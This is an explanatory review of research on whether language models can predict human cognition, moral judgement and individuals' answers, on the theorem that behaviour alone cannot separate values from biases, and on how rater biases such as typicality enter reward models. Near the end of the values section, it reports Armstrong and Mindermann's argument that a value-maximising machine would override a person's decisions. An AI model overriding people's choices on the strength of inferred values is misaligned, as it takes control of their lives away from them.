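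In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. Using eight of the models and 27 experiments, they measured how much of a model's improvement over guessing remained when they removed information. Without instructions, 84% remained. But when they replaced what participants saw and won with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than guessing. This may be partly because the models had never trained on such vague text, but it is still hard to explain if they were only continuing a pattern of key presses.

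The same models transferred poorly to new experiments. On the experiments in Psych-101, all fourteen predicted new participants better than the best model without the extra training, but only three did so on eighteen experiments from outside it. Larger models transferred better, which is encouraging for Centaur because it is five times the size of the largest of the fourteen. There is also some doubt about how much the fine-tuning contributes. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that some ordinary language models came close to Centaur's accuracy on the spaceship task when given a description of it.

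Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that Centaur's developers had not responded to its questions about Liu and Ding's study. The closest thing to a reply is a later paper from a larger group that includes Zhu, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). It presents Psych-201, a dataset three and a half times the size of the old one. On the new tasks, Centaur predicted people better than the original Llama by 0.28 standard deviations on average, with a standard error of 0.10. This suggests that some of what Centaur learned carries over to unfamiliar experiments, though it doesn't settle what the model relies on. The gain is modest given the developers' claim that Centaur could predict behaviour in any experiment expressible in language.

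### Predicting one step is easier than behaving like a person

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, suspected that Centaur might often be right just by predicting that people will keep doing what they did before, and so miss changes in their behaviour. In the usual test, Centaur sees what the participant really did before each new prediction, so its mistakes never build up. They instead let it play by itself, adding its own choices and winnings to the transcript.

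In one game, the better of two slot machines became the worse halfway through. People notice after a few rounds and switch. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the worse machine to the end. The instruction-tuned version of Llama predicted individual choices less accurately but switched more convincingly. The comparison data for this game came from a simulated learner, not from people. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur also made many more errors than people do.

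Namazova and colleagues disagree with Binz and colleagues, who made Centaur, about one task. People choosing between slot machines explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing on its own, won about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its choices did not change as people's do when more turns remained. Both findings may be correct, because Centaur could explore as much as people do on average without adjusting to the number of turns left as they do.

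In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment. Memory is an obvious concern, since people forget what they saw a minute ago and a language model can consult the whole transcript. Bowers and colleagues also argue that successful prediction would explain nothing about how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar case, adding that the same method would probably fit any data with enough regularity, human or not. These are good reasons not to treat Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a model can be a useful predictor without explaining how people think. The implausible behaviour is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use Centaur on new cases.

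### Moral judgements

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Dillion and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 rated 464 moral scenarios. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, where 1 is the maximum. On this evidence alone, moral judgement looks like one of the easier things to predict.

An older project, Delphi, addressed this question directly by training a model on crowdsourced moral judgements. The Allen Institute for AI put the model online in 2021. Schröder and colleagues report that the version Jiang and colleagues described in 2025 handled complex situations and did substantially better than general models such as GPT-4. It also inherited biases and cultural limitations from the people who supplied its data. Its makers recommended combining such models with systems that represent moral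 theories explicitly, which suggests they did not expect more judgements alone to fix these problems.

Schröder and colleagues suspected that the 0.95 depended on familiar wording. They took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, to give each a very different meaning. The table gives average ratings for four of them, where negative numbers mean immoral and positive ones mean moral.

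| Original → reworded scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers → notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

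In the first three cases, people changed their minds and the model's judgements hardly changed. In the last, the model's judgement changed more than people's did, so it did respond to some rewording. People also disagreed more about all four reworded versions, which left less of a shared judgement to predict. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and Schröder and colleagues accept that larger models make fewer mistakes of this sort, but they found discrepancies with Centaur too. A current model would probably notice the mosquito, but testing it on the original 464 scenarios could not have shown that. A model that condemns closing a door on anyone elderly would get the original neighbour scenario right, as would one that understands why it is rude.

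A model can also match people's verdicts while attributing different motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked people and five models about a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to a hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as people did, but they rated the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, competitive motives also affected the verdict less than they did for people. If a new case depended on whether the doctor wanted to ruin a rival, agreement on the earlier cases would be a poor guide to what these models would predict.

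### Simulating a particular person

All of these moral comparisons used averages over many people. Predicting what one person will say is harder, and success is also harder to define because people contradict themselves.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, later updated with 2026 models) studied 1,052 American adults. Each one talked with an AI interviewer about their life and views for about two hours, then answered surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, different amounts of this material and told it to answer as that person would. They tested it on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They withheld the person's answers to those questions and dropped questions that overlapped too much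 with the material. Two weeks later, the participants answered again.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer, the same for everyone | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Both, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
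| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of this work became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the simulations' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers on a retest, not the share of answers that matched. On that measure, the combined interview and survey would now score 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% without using any information about the individual. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own retest a simulation closes. The most common answer matches 59.3% of the time and the retest 79.5%, a gap of 20.2 points. Interview and survey together close 13.5 points of it, or about two thirds, while demographic facts close about one point.

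A person's consistency is a useful benchmark for a model's predictions, but a model can exceed it. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and slips at random otherwise. Two of their answers will agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), because either one may be a slip. A model that always gave the usual answer would match them 90% of the time. So a simulation that equalled the retest figure could still be improved.

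The interviews improved predictions of attitudes and personality, but not of choices in the games. The simulation's average error on the games was 0.27 with only demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The simulated players also stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most money. This is a problem for learning values, because the games are where people gave up real money for fairness or trust.

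Binz and colleagues (2026) found something similar across Psych-201. They told models a participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. Predictions of that participant's choices changed by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Describing someone to a model can make its answers sound like that person without making them more accurate.

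The choice of measure can hide this. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 people so that researchers could build "digital twins", models that answer as those people. When the people were retested, their answers matched their earlier ones 81.7% of the time, averaged over 17 tasks. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) then compared twins with their human counterparts in 19 new studies, and measured both how close each twin's answers were to the person's and whether the twins' answers rose and fell with the people's. Twins can score well on the first measure and fail the second. If half of a group answers 4 on a seven-point scale and the other half answers 5, twins that all answer 4.5 are each off by half a point. Their accuracy, measured as one minus the error divided by the range, is 92%, even though they give the same answer for everyone.

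### Why good averages can hide failures on new cases

A model can do badly on unusual cases without its overall accuracy falling enough for anyone to notice. Suppose a model predicts 95% of judgements correctly, and 2% of the test cases are unusual. If its accuracy on the unusual cases dropped from 95% to 40%, its overall accuracy would fall only to 93.9%. If it got all of them wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 93.1%.

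Adding more test cases of the same kind doesn't help, because the proportion of unusual ones stays the same. The losses of Oh and Gobet's eight most comparable models differed by at most 0.028 on new participants in old experiments, but by up to 0.244 on new experiments. Results on the old experiments would therefore have given almost no indication of which model would best predict the new ones.

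This happens because many different rules can fit the same ordinary cases. Before the aeroplane, a rule that landowners control all the air above their land would have predicted nearly the same verdicts as a rule that they control only as much of it as they can use. A model learning from those verdicts would have had little reason to prefer either rule, because the cases that separate them had not come up yet.

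Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical result by van Rooij and colleagues that no practical method can learn, from observations alone, to respond as people would to every possible input. This rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a given model will fail on the questions people actually ask it. To find that out, researchers have to test the model on cases that differ from its training data in known ways, for example by rewording scenarios or holding back whole studies. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) takes the second approach with a newer model called Chiron, keeping 15 social science experiments and four complete sets of questionnaires out of training. Researchers had already thought to run these studies, so they are a weaker test than a situation nobody has faced.

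### Predicting biased choices

A model that predicts human choices well must also predict the biased ones, including the preference reversals in the betting experiments. Predicting those reversals would show that the model had learned how the question affects the answer, but not that it had learned which bet the students valued more.

Training a model to help people can make it worse at predicting them. Binz and colleagues (2026) found that base models almost always predicted people better than versions trained further to follow instructions or to reason. The gap was among the largest on reasoning tasks, and it has grown in recent generations of Qwen, a Chinese family of models. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human heuristics and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

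Prediction can still help uncover the heuristics people use. In one experiment, people chose between two products rated by four experts, whose reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product favoured by a more reliable expert over the one with more positive ratings. A human-readable formula that combined counting ratings with following reliable experts fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

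Here the experts' stated reliability gives us a standard, so we can work out when counting positive ratings leads people to the worse product. There is no such standard for how much weight to give a kidney patient's age. Even if a model perfectly predicted what people would decide, we still wouldn't know how much of the decision reflects their values and how much reflects a bias.

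## Can values be told apart from the biases mixed in with them?

Every morning, a man buys a packet of cigarettes at the kiosk outside his station. He may be acting rationally because he enjoys smoking enough to accept the risk. He may care more about his health but lack the willpower to walk past the kiosk. Or he may hate smoking and perversely choose what he hates. All three explanations predict that he will buy another packet tomorrow, so we couldn't tell which is true even if we predicted his behaviour perfectly. An assistant meant to serve his values should find him cheaper cigarettes if he enjoys smoking, but a route that avoids the kiosk if he is trying to stop.

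The smoker's case is an example of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour can separate a person's values from their biases. They also argued that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help. A learner needs extra assumptions about what people are like. Much of the research on this problem concerns which assumptions to make and what happens when they are wrong.

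### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. A reward function gives a number to every action in every situation, and represents what the person values. A planner is the rule, with all its biases, that turns those values into behaviour. The result is a policy, which specifies what the person would do in each situation. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then:

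p(R) = π

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward R from the policy π. Fitting a reward model to raters' choices is a simple case, where the choices are the policy and the Bradley-Terry model is the assumed planner. Under that model, raters pick the higher-scored answer except when they make random errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner starts with complete knowledge of π, so it can already predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing from watching further. It still can't find R, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π. Every reward function therefore fits the smoker's behaviour, including one that rewards only stamp collecting.

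Other ambiguities in inferring values are less serious. Doubling all of someone's values leaves their ranking unchanged, so it hardly matters that behaviour can't reveal the scale. If two reward functions recommend the same action in one setting, watching a rational person in other settings may show which one they have. But watching the smoker at work, on holiday and in hospital doesn't separate values from biases, because it only adds behaviour to π, and a planner that ignores the reward function can output that behaviour too.

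This ignorance could lead an assistant to choose badly. Its regret, in the technical sense, is the gap between the value of what it does and the value of the best thing it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the greatest regret that any behaviour could incur under any reward function.

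Suppose the assistant can either buy cigarettes for the smoker or not, and each outcome is worth between −1 and 1 to him. The greatest possible regret is 2, from choosing an outcome worth −1 over one worth 1. An assistant that always buys could have a regret of 2, and so could one that never buys. If the assistant tosses a coin instead, then in the worst case it averages 0 when it could have achieved 1. Its worst-case regret is therefore 1, half the maximum, and no other strategy can do better.

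Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts alone never imply what ought to be. The smoker's purchases are facts, and they don't by themselves imply what an assistant ought to do for him.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Explaining a person's behaviour with a planner that ignores their values seems contrived, and scientists usually reject such explanations in favour of simpler ones. This preference is known as Occam's razor. Its most general version measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the explanation's starting probability, so one that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely.

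Surprisingly, the cheats turn out to be among the simplest explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three, which they call degenerate.

| Pair | Reward function | Planner | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Outputs π whatever the values are | He wants nothing and buys cigarettes anyway |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate value | He wants everything he does, including missing his train |
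| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate value | He dislikes everything he does and always does it |

Any planner and reward function that fit the smoker together describe his behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function produces π. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself. Each pair in the table consists of π plus a few lines of code, such as "give 1 to the action that π would take and 0 to any other", so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

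The same trick can reverse any explanation made up of a planner and a reward function. If we turn every value in the reward function into its negative and have the planner flip the signs back before it starts, the behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer. The explanation that the smoker values health but gives in to cravings is therefore about as simple as the explanation that he values illness and has a planner that gets the sign wrong. An assistant that relies on simplicity has little basis for choosing between keeping him healthy and making him ill.

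Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how irrational the person is in each situation, which π alone doesn't determine. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. In one experiment, the number was the last digits of the participants' social security numbers. A full explanation would need to cover why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person. They present this part of the argument as a conjecture because they have no formal definition of "reasonable", and finding one would probably mean solving the original problem.

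Some obvious fixes fail. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the degenerate pairs. Neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function, since each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would rule out all three pairs, but it would still allow a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

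The conjecture is the easiest part of the argument to doubt. Human brains may have separate machinery for valuing and for planning. If so, the shortest program for the smoker's behaviour might use both, and the degenerate pairs, which wrap that program in extra code, would be slightly longer than the true explanation. Occam's razor could then favour the true explanation, because each extra bit halves the probability and even a few lines of code contain many bits. However, such a small difference in length depends on the programming language, since something that takes a few lines in one language may be built into another.

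Another objection is that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists rely on simplicity without trouble, even though one could build the universe's starting conditions into its laws and have those laws ignore any other starting conditions. This ambiguity is harmless in physics because both versions predict the same events. But an assistant acts on the reward function alone, so a wrong split between values and planning changes what it does.

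### Assumptions that make inference possible

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, separating values from biases requires a normative assumption about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake, which can't be learned from behaviour alone. One example is the assumption that people mostly do what serves their values. This rules out the perverse smoker, but it leaves open whether the man enjoys smoking or is weak-willed. Attempts to correct for raters' biases when training language models rely on the same kind of assumption.

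Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, listed some biases a person might have and inferred the person's values and biases together. They concentrated on false beliefs and on hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate rewards far more weight than slightly later ones. In one simple version, a reward that is d days away keeps only 1/(1 + d) of its value. Then $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so a person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

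People with this bias behave differently depending on whether they anticipate it. Evans and colleagues simulated someone walking through a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. A naive walker sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated walker takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. Someone who liked doughnuts more would have no reason to make this detour. Similarly, if the smoker walks round the block to avoid the kiosk, he probably doesn't think the pleasure is worth the risk.

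Evans and colleagues' program calculated the probability of many combinations of values, beliefs, discounting and random noise, given the walks. In one test, the walker ended up at the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, whereas a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts.

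The evidence that people reason the same way is mixed. Of 50 people who saw these three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, but the margin of error was seven points, so opinion may have been evenly split. The result was clearer among 120 people who had already seen the walker go to the café twice. They gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

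The method works because it considers only a few kinds of planner and excludes those that act against their values or ignore them. It also assumes which desires count. The program treats the full value of each meal as what the walker really wants and the extra appeal of a nearby doughnut as a bias. Most people would accept that distinction for cigarettes, but they might not accept it for someone who breaks a strict diet to share a friend's birthday cake.

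Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn from data how people plan, including their biases. They simulated people moving through small mazes with rewards and penalties on seven of the squares. Some planned rationally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting. Half of the simulated people also made random slips. A neural network learned how they planned and used this to infer what they valued. Shah and colleagues then measured how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred values.

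| What the learner knew or assumed | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| People are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| People are rational apart from random slips | 79.7% |
| People are close to rational, and their biases can be learned | 86.4% |
| The true values in 7,000 of 8,000 examples | 89.5% |
| Nothing about rationality | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A network that learned values and biases together, without assuming that people were close to rational, recovered almost nothing of what they valued. Yet it predicted their behaviour better than the networks in the other rows. When Shah and colleagues rearranged the walls, it predicted 72% of a rational person's moves, compared with at most 64% for the others.

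Learning the biases also had a drawback, because the network could plan only approximately. For people who made no random slips, an exact planning program that ignored their biases recovered 88% to 99% of the possible reward, more than the learned planners in every case. With random slips, its results fell as low as 9%. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning biases from data and building in known ones. Better networks should reduce the errors from approximate planning, but they would not fix the failure in the last row, which comes from a missing assumption.

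### Irrational behaviour can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a learner can often infer values better from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one, if it knows which bias the person has. They altered the standard equation for planning ahead to simulate people who were short-sighted, too optimistic or convinced that they controlled random events. In small decision problems, every kind of irrationality they tested except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some setting at which the learner inferred values better than it did from a rational person.

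The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the more strongly someone prefers one option to another, the more often he chooses it. How often a wavering smoker decides against buying cigarettes therefore shows how much more he values health. A perfectly rational smoker's choices don't show this, because he never buys cigarettes whether he values health slightly more or a thousand times more.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible sets of values. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they valued, and the learner typically gave their true values a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the learner typically gave the true values of these short-sighted drivers a probability of 50%.

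A related problem arises with people who are still learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who, over time, does about as well as they would have done with the best fixed strategy. According to this 2026 paper, such a person's behaviour reveals their favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how they rank the others. An observer can estimate that ranking if the person chooses with Bradley-Terry-style randomness, because the person then sometimes picks even poor options.

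To infer people's values from their behaviour, a learner needs to know how they are biased. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated irrational people as rational apart from random slips, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Standard reward models make a similar assumption about raters. But the learner didn't need a perfect model of the bias. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another, still worked much better than assuming random slips.

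These results come from simulated people because, as Chan and colleagues explain, testing real people would require knowing what they truly value. Any method of finding that out would already depend on assumptions about their biases.

### How wrong can the assumed planner be?

Any planner that researchers write down will be at least slightly wrong about real people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed mathematically that even very mild errors in the planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred values. Better psychology may therefore not solve the problem gradually, as it would if small errors in the planner led to equally small errors in the values.

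Some errors are harmless. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a learner that uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model for more than two options. If it has the wrong β, it still ranks every course of action correctly, because β only stretches or shrinks the scores. If it needs to find only the best course of action, it can be wrong about the planner in many more ways, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. This condition fails for a smoker who would do better to quit but usually gives in and smokes.

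Wrong assumptions about patience are much more dangerous. Most planners include a discount rate, which sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. Skalse and Abate measure the error in the inferred values on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the values rank all courses of action correctly. If the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5.

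A small error about patience can matter this much because large gains and losses may cancel out. A man might gain 990 points of value from picking up a packet of cigarettes and lose 1,000 points when he finishes it the next day. If he values tomorrow at 99% of today, the loss is worth 990 now, so he behaves like a man who is indifferent to cigarettes. A learner that assumes he values tomorrow at 98% of today would count the loss as 980, which makes the two men's values differ by 10 points a packet. But both men behave the same way, so the learner infers the same values for both and must be wrong about at least one.

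Hardly anyone has values like these, which partly explains why Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic than Chan and colleagues. Skalse and Abate looked for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, while Chan and colleagues measured average results for a limited set. A learner could exclude strange reward functions, but that would add another assumption about what people value.

Even with a correct planner, inferred values may not carry over to new situations. Suppose the smoker sometimes chats with the kiosk's owner when he buys cigarettes. His visits show how much he values the trip on average, but not how much of that value comes from the chat. If a vending machine replaces the owner, the learner can't tell whether the smoker would still want to go.

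### Stated goals, regret and other people's opinions

The theorem is about behaviour, but people also say what they want. The smoker may tell his friends that he wants to stop, and feel ashamed after every packet. Evans and colleagues mention a similar person, whose behaviour a model could predict well without identifying what that person values.

Formally, this extra evidence doesn't solve the problem. A policy covers everything a person does, including what he says, and a planner can produce the words "I want to stop" just as it can produce a purchase. A man who enjoys smoking might say the same thing to please his doctor. To learn from the statement, we have to assume that people usually mean what they say about their goals. That modest assumption makes the statement strong evidence that the smoker is weak-willed.

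People's statements about their values can also be unreliable, as the research on constructed preferences and non-attitudes showed. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same concern about people's assessments of their own values and rationality. The order of questions can change how people describe their values. In an experiment by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of the options.

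Regret is hard to interpret too. If the smoker regrets in the evening every cigarette he smoked that morning, his two judgements conflict, and the theorem provides no reason to side with either. Most of us would trust the evening judgement, because he is then free of the craving and can think about the consequences. But people also regret sensible bets that happened to lose. A learner therefore needs a rule for which regrets to count, and that rule is a normative assumption.

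Other people's opinions may be more useful. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. Since the theorem applies to humans as well as machines, they conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation. A machine could pick up these assumptions by learning from people's judgements of one another, but it would also pick up their disagreements. In one study Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

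Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest examining how a person reaches a decision. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing confidently, as though he had the one unlikely pair of cards that would beat it. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She might do this because she wants his money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and trusts his confidence. Examining her reasoning would show which aim she had, as long as the observer could tell which parts of it were about the cards and which were about Bob.

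Language models seem to make the problem much less severe in practice. A base model trains on many descriptions of people giving in to temptation, so it can describe the smoker as weak-willed without considering every program that could output his purchases. It has in effect absorbed many human normative assumptions. The theorem still holds, but it covers learners that have only behaviour and a preference for simplicity, and a language model starts with much more.

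Human writing contains conflicting assumptions. It includes the views of doctors, tobacco advertisers and smokers who resent being called weak. A base model learns to predict all of them, and someone still has to decide whose view an assistant should act on.

The theorem therefore matters most where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. People can reject the perverse smoker without an algorithm. But when someone works eighty hours a week, even close friends may disagree about whether this is devotion or compulsion, and more records of the hours worked would not help them decide.

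### Do people have consistent preferences underneath?

The simulated people in these studies had true values because researchers had programmed them in. Economists have long disputed whether real people have a consistent set of values beneath their biases. They often measure welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied, but findings such as the preference reversals in the betting experiments make it unclear which preferences to use. A common response is preference purification, which treats inconsistencies as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly.

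Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed two influential ways of dealing with inconsistent choices. In their 2004 model of addiction, a cue such as the smell of smoke can put an addict into a "hot" state, in which they take the drug regardless of their preferences. The addict's choices in a "cold" state do reveal their preferences. On this account, the smoker's purchase at the kiosk may be a mistake.

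Their more cautious 2009 proposal relies on choices without assuming hidden preferences. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. If the smoker buys cigarettes at the kiosk but refuses them at home, the method doesn't rank smoking against abstaining. An analyst can exclude the kiosk purchases, but only with evidence that something went wrong there, such as the smoker misunderstanding his options. The analyst again needs a normative assumption to decide what counts as going wrong.

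Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that purification implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent with true preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that produces errors. This picture assumes that the inner agent is rational and gives no account of its psychology. Even with complete information and flawless logic, the smoker might still crave cigarettes when he smelled smoke and not at other times. A craving isn't an error in reasoning, so removing his mistakes would not necessarily leave one consistent preference ranking.

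*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is reasoning well, from structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together. The defence relies only on structural rationality, so purification means making a person's existing attitudes coherent and doesn't require the dubious psychology of an inner agent. But this may not produce a unique answer, since the smoker could become coherent either by giving up cigarettes or by giving up the wish to quit.

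*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result based on four axioms. One requires that what is good for the smoker should not depend on context, such as whether he is at the kiosk or at home. Another, consumer sovereignty, gives authority to his own choices. If his choices change with the context, it is hard to see how both axioms could hold. Approaches to the problem differ mainly in which of these two axioms they use to infer welfare from behaviour.

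If Infante and colleagues are right, there may be no single answer to what the smoker really values, and so no true reward function for an assistant to find. The assistant could still help by telling him how often he buys cigarettes after saying he won't, or by letting him decide in the evening which route he will take in the morning.

An assistant that was sure of the smoker's true values might go further and override his decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person pursues their values imperfectly, a machine that maximises those values achieves more of them by overriding the person's decisions. They acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination, so the smoker's loss of control over his own life would not count against overriding him.

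## Which biases of human raters end up in trained models?

If behaviour alone can't separate values from biases, a reward model fitted to raters' choices will learn some of each. Training can copy a bias, amplify it or introduce a new one. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A reward model that scores longer answers higher to the same slight degree has copied their bias. If a chatbot trained with that reward model then pads almost every answer, training has amplified the bias. A reward model might also score answers with emojis higher because some winning answers happened to contain them, although the raters didn't care about emojis. Better raters might not prevent a new bias like this, though they would help with a copied one.

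### Typicality bias

If you ask a chatbot five times for a joke about coffee, you may get the same joke five times. Researchers call this narrowing of a model's outputs mode collapse, and they have mostly attributed it to the training algorithm. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters also contribute to it. Psychologists have found that people like things better after seeing them often, and that they judge text that is easy to process to be truer and of higher quality. Raters may therefore have a typicality bias, a tendency to rate familiar, predictable text higher than equally good unusual text.

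A base model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, so the probability it gives an answer is a reasonable measure of how typical the answer is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues write the score that fits raters' choices as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_base(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the request, y is an answer, r_true is the answer's real quality, and π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives that answer. The number α is the strength of the typicality bias, and ε(x) covers anything that shifts the scores of all answers to a request equally. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher score.

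Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each answer, that maximises

(average of r under π) − λ KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here λ is the drift penalty, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures movement as the average of log(π/π_base) over the answers π produces. For simplicity, this version measures movement from the base model itself.

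To find the best policy, define π*(y) = π_base(y) exp(r(y)/λ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximise then equals λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so the best policy is π*.

The last step is to put the biased score into π*. The typicality term becomes exp(α log π_base/λ), which is π_base to the power α/λ. The term ε(x) multiplies every answer's probability by the same factor, so it cancels. This leaves

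π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/λ), where γ = 1 + α/λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Equally good answers have the same r_true factor, so their relative odds depend only on the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ. Without typicality bias, γ would be 1 and training would not change the odds between two equally good jokes. Typicality bias makes γ greater than 1, so training shifts the odds towards the joke that was already more likely.

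### How strong is the bias?

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that raters had scored as equally correct, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and at 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

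With α = 0.57 and λ = 0.1, γ is 6.7. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the base model is twice as likely to produce the first as the second. After ideal training, the model is 2^6.7, or about 100, times as likely to produce the first.

That size is only illustrative, because the derivation uses the probability of a whole answer, while the fit used the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). If both jokes are 20 tokens long, averaging makes the difference between their log-probabilities a twentieth as large, and the same α turns odds of 2 to 1 into about 2.4 to 1.

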